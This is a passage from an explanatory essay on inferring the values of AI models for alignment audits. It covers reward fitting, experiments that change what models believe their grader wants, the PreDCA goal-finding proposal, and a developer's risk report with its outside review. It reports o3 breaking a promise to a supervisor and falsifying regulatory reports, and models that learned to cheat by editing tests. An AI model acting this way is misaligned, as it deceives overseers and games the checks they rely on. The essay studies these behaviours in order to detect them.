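The fitting produced one reward in each of 60 rounds. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but differed in size, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly favouring non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, since a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a weakness for an auditor, because rewards that score insults and compliments similarly could still score a refusal to answer differently, and the test would not show which of them the model follows.

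The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, in small models, researchers can recover a useful approximation to a goal they already suspect. It doesn't show that the method would find a goal nobody had thought of.

### Whether the values do anything

A derived value function may only summarise behaviour, since one exists even for a program that picks words from a table. To predict how a system will behave in new situations, an observer needs a reason to think the summary will still hold. The best reason would be that the system uses something like these values to make its choices.

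Testing whether a derived value drives behaviour means changing that value and seeing whether behaviour changes too. Researchers have done this for forecasts of success by switching off value neurons, but those forecasts aren't goals. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believes its grader wants.

They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party wanted and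 never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure was

gap = log-odds of a style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of the same style when the grader prefers the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method against known answers, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. An early form of the method, which described only one party's preference at a time, failed this check. A model trained to please the leadership adopted a style favoured by EU law because it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law. When two parties' preferences conflicted, the method identified the right party for all three models on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please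 users was measured as slightly favouring the grader.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that model, which had learned its goal least well and came from an original model that already favoured the grader. This is plausible, and the gap had moved toward the users compared with the original. But it also means the sign of a single measurement can be wrong even when the measured change between two models is right.

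They then used the method on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it can't finish without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

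| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If the softmax rule holds, the last column is how much the belief changes the relative value of breaking the promise, in units of the temperature. The late model also falsified regulatory reports much more often when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing.

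This is stronger evidence about motives than any fit to a record, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from inside a model as well. Anthropic found that pushing activations in its model Claude Fable 5 against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

Still, they measured only how strongly a belief affects behaviour, which is less than a value function. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it in order to avoid being changed and pursue something else later. Either motive would produce the same gap, as Højmark and colleagues point out. The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

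### After more training

The o3 results are also the best evidence here against assuming that values persist. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages against every other party. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the late model hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general. Anyone who derived the model's values at the early stage would have underestimated how much the grader's wishes would later matter.

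Training on a different goal can produce larger changes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, supplied two models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks by editing the tests. When choosing between two ways of building a list, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

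Højmark and colleagues suspect that the safety training developers add before releasing a model may not correct the problem. A model whose goal is the grader's approval could learn what the grader rewards during safety training and keep the same goal. Their experiments don't test this, and the trend over time comes from a single training run. It is safest to treat derived values as describing one version of a model and to derive them again after each training stage. That is expensive with this method, which needed 36 separately trained copies of o3 at each stage for the coding styles alone.

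### Looking for goals in a program or a world model

Some researchers would rather infer an agent's goals from the process that produces its behaviour than from the behaviour itself. The most developed example is Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a theoretical proposal for aligning a very capable AI. The AI would search its own beliefs about the world for agents that caused it to exist, identify its users among them, infer what they want and help them get it.

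*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal derived from it, keeps the central idea and drops much of the mathematics. An AI learns a model that predicts the world, and a separate program finds the part of that model that represents a human operator. It then scores each utility function U that the operator might have:

score of U = 2^(−bits needed to describe U) ÷ (share of random policies that do at least as well as the operator's under U).

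The first factor favours simple goals, and the second favours goals that the operator is good at achieving.

Suppose the can-collecting robot could follow any of 1,000 equally likely policies, and its actual policy collects more cans than any other. Only one policy in 1,000 does as well, so dividing the score for "collect cans" by that share multiplies it by 1,000. The scores for "avoid cans" and for a utility of zero everywhere don't increase, because under either one every policy does at least as well as the robot's. A utility function that rewards whatever the robot does would also gain a factor of 1,000, but specifying one policy out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which cancels the gain.

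The score therefore rules out several of the degenerate answers that are a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. It does this by assuming that agents are usually competent and have simple goals, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. It also needs a baseline, which here is the distribution of random policies.

The larger advantage of a program over a record of what an agent did is that the program determines what the agent would do in any situation. If someone could find the relevant program inside a neural network, they could run it in situations that have never occurred, which would close the gap between sound and faulty tests.

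According to the proposal itself, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network's model of the world. In PreDCA, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform does this in theory by checking whether the AI's beliefs are consistent with a program having given a different output. If they are, the program didn't run. Nobody has a practical version for neural networks, and the simplified proposal has been tried only in a very small example.

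The search might also find the wrong agents. A chess program has a simpler goal than a person and pursues it more competently, so it would score higher. The proposal relies on a classifier to identify the operator, and PreDCA adds the requirement that the agent helped bring the AI into existence.

Both proposals are meant to find out what people want so that an AI can pursue it. An auditor could apply the same score to the AI itself, and the 2022 proposal mentions this use for its agent detector. The auditor would first have to locate the AI's decision-making. This is easier if engineers have built it as a separate search program, as the proposal assumes, but one of its contributors later doubted that advanced AI would be built that way.

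### Uses that need fewer assumptions

Derived values can be useful even if they don't support the full argument. They are most reliable for comparing two versions of a model. If an observer applies the same method to both, many errors affect both results and cancel, as a shared baseline did for the fed and starved worms. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that if their documents describing the grader were more persuasive than the rest, this could distort the result for any one model but couldn't explain a rise from one stage of training to the next.

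Derived values could also flag unexpected preferences. Suppose the inferred reward for a coding assistant goes up when it edits test files. A developer can then look for cases of the assistant editing tests, even though the reward may not be unique and the assistant may not represent it. Checking wastes some time if the alarm is false, but otherwise reveals a fault before release. Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest watching their gap during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader has begun to reward something the developers didn't intend. They say this needs further validation.

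An observer can also distinguish between two candidate rewards by putting the model in a situation where they predict different behavior, such as a faulty test. Derived values can therefore provide evidence against alignment more easily than for it. One dangerous preference, confirmed in a new situation, is enough to show that a model is misaligned, but concluding from a clean result that it is aligned still requires defending all five premises.

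Developers already have to make such a case by other means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training the models received, and an assessment of their alignment. One limitation it lists, again a problem of missing situations, is that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

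METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

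To fill that gap, a method for deriving values would have to find dangerous goals that nobody had specified in advance. Joselowitz and colleagues knew they were looking for toxicity, and Højmark and colleagues for deference to a grader. In a harder test, one team would train a hidden goal into a large model, and another team would try to recover it from the model's transitions with no hint of what it is.
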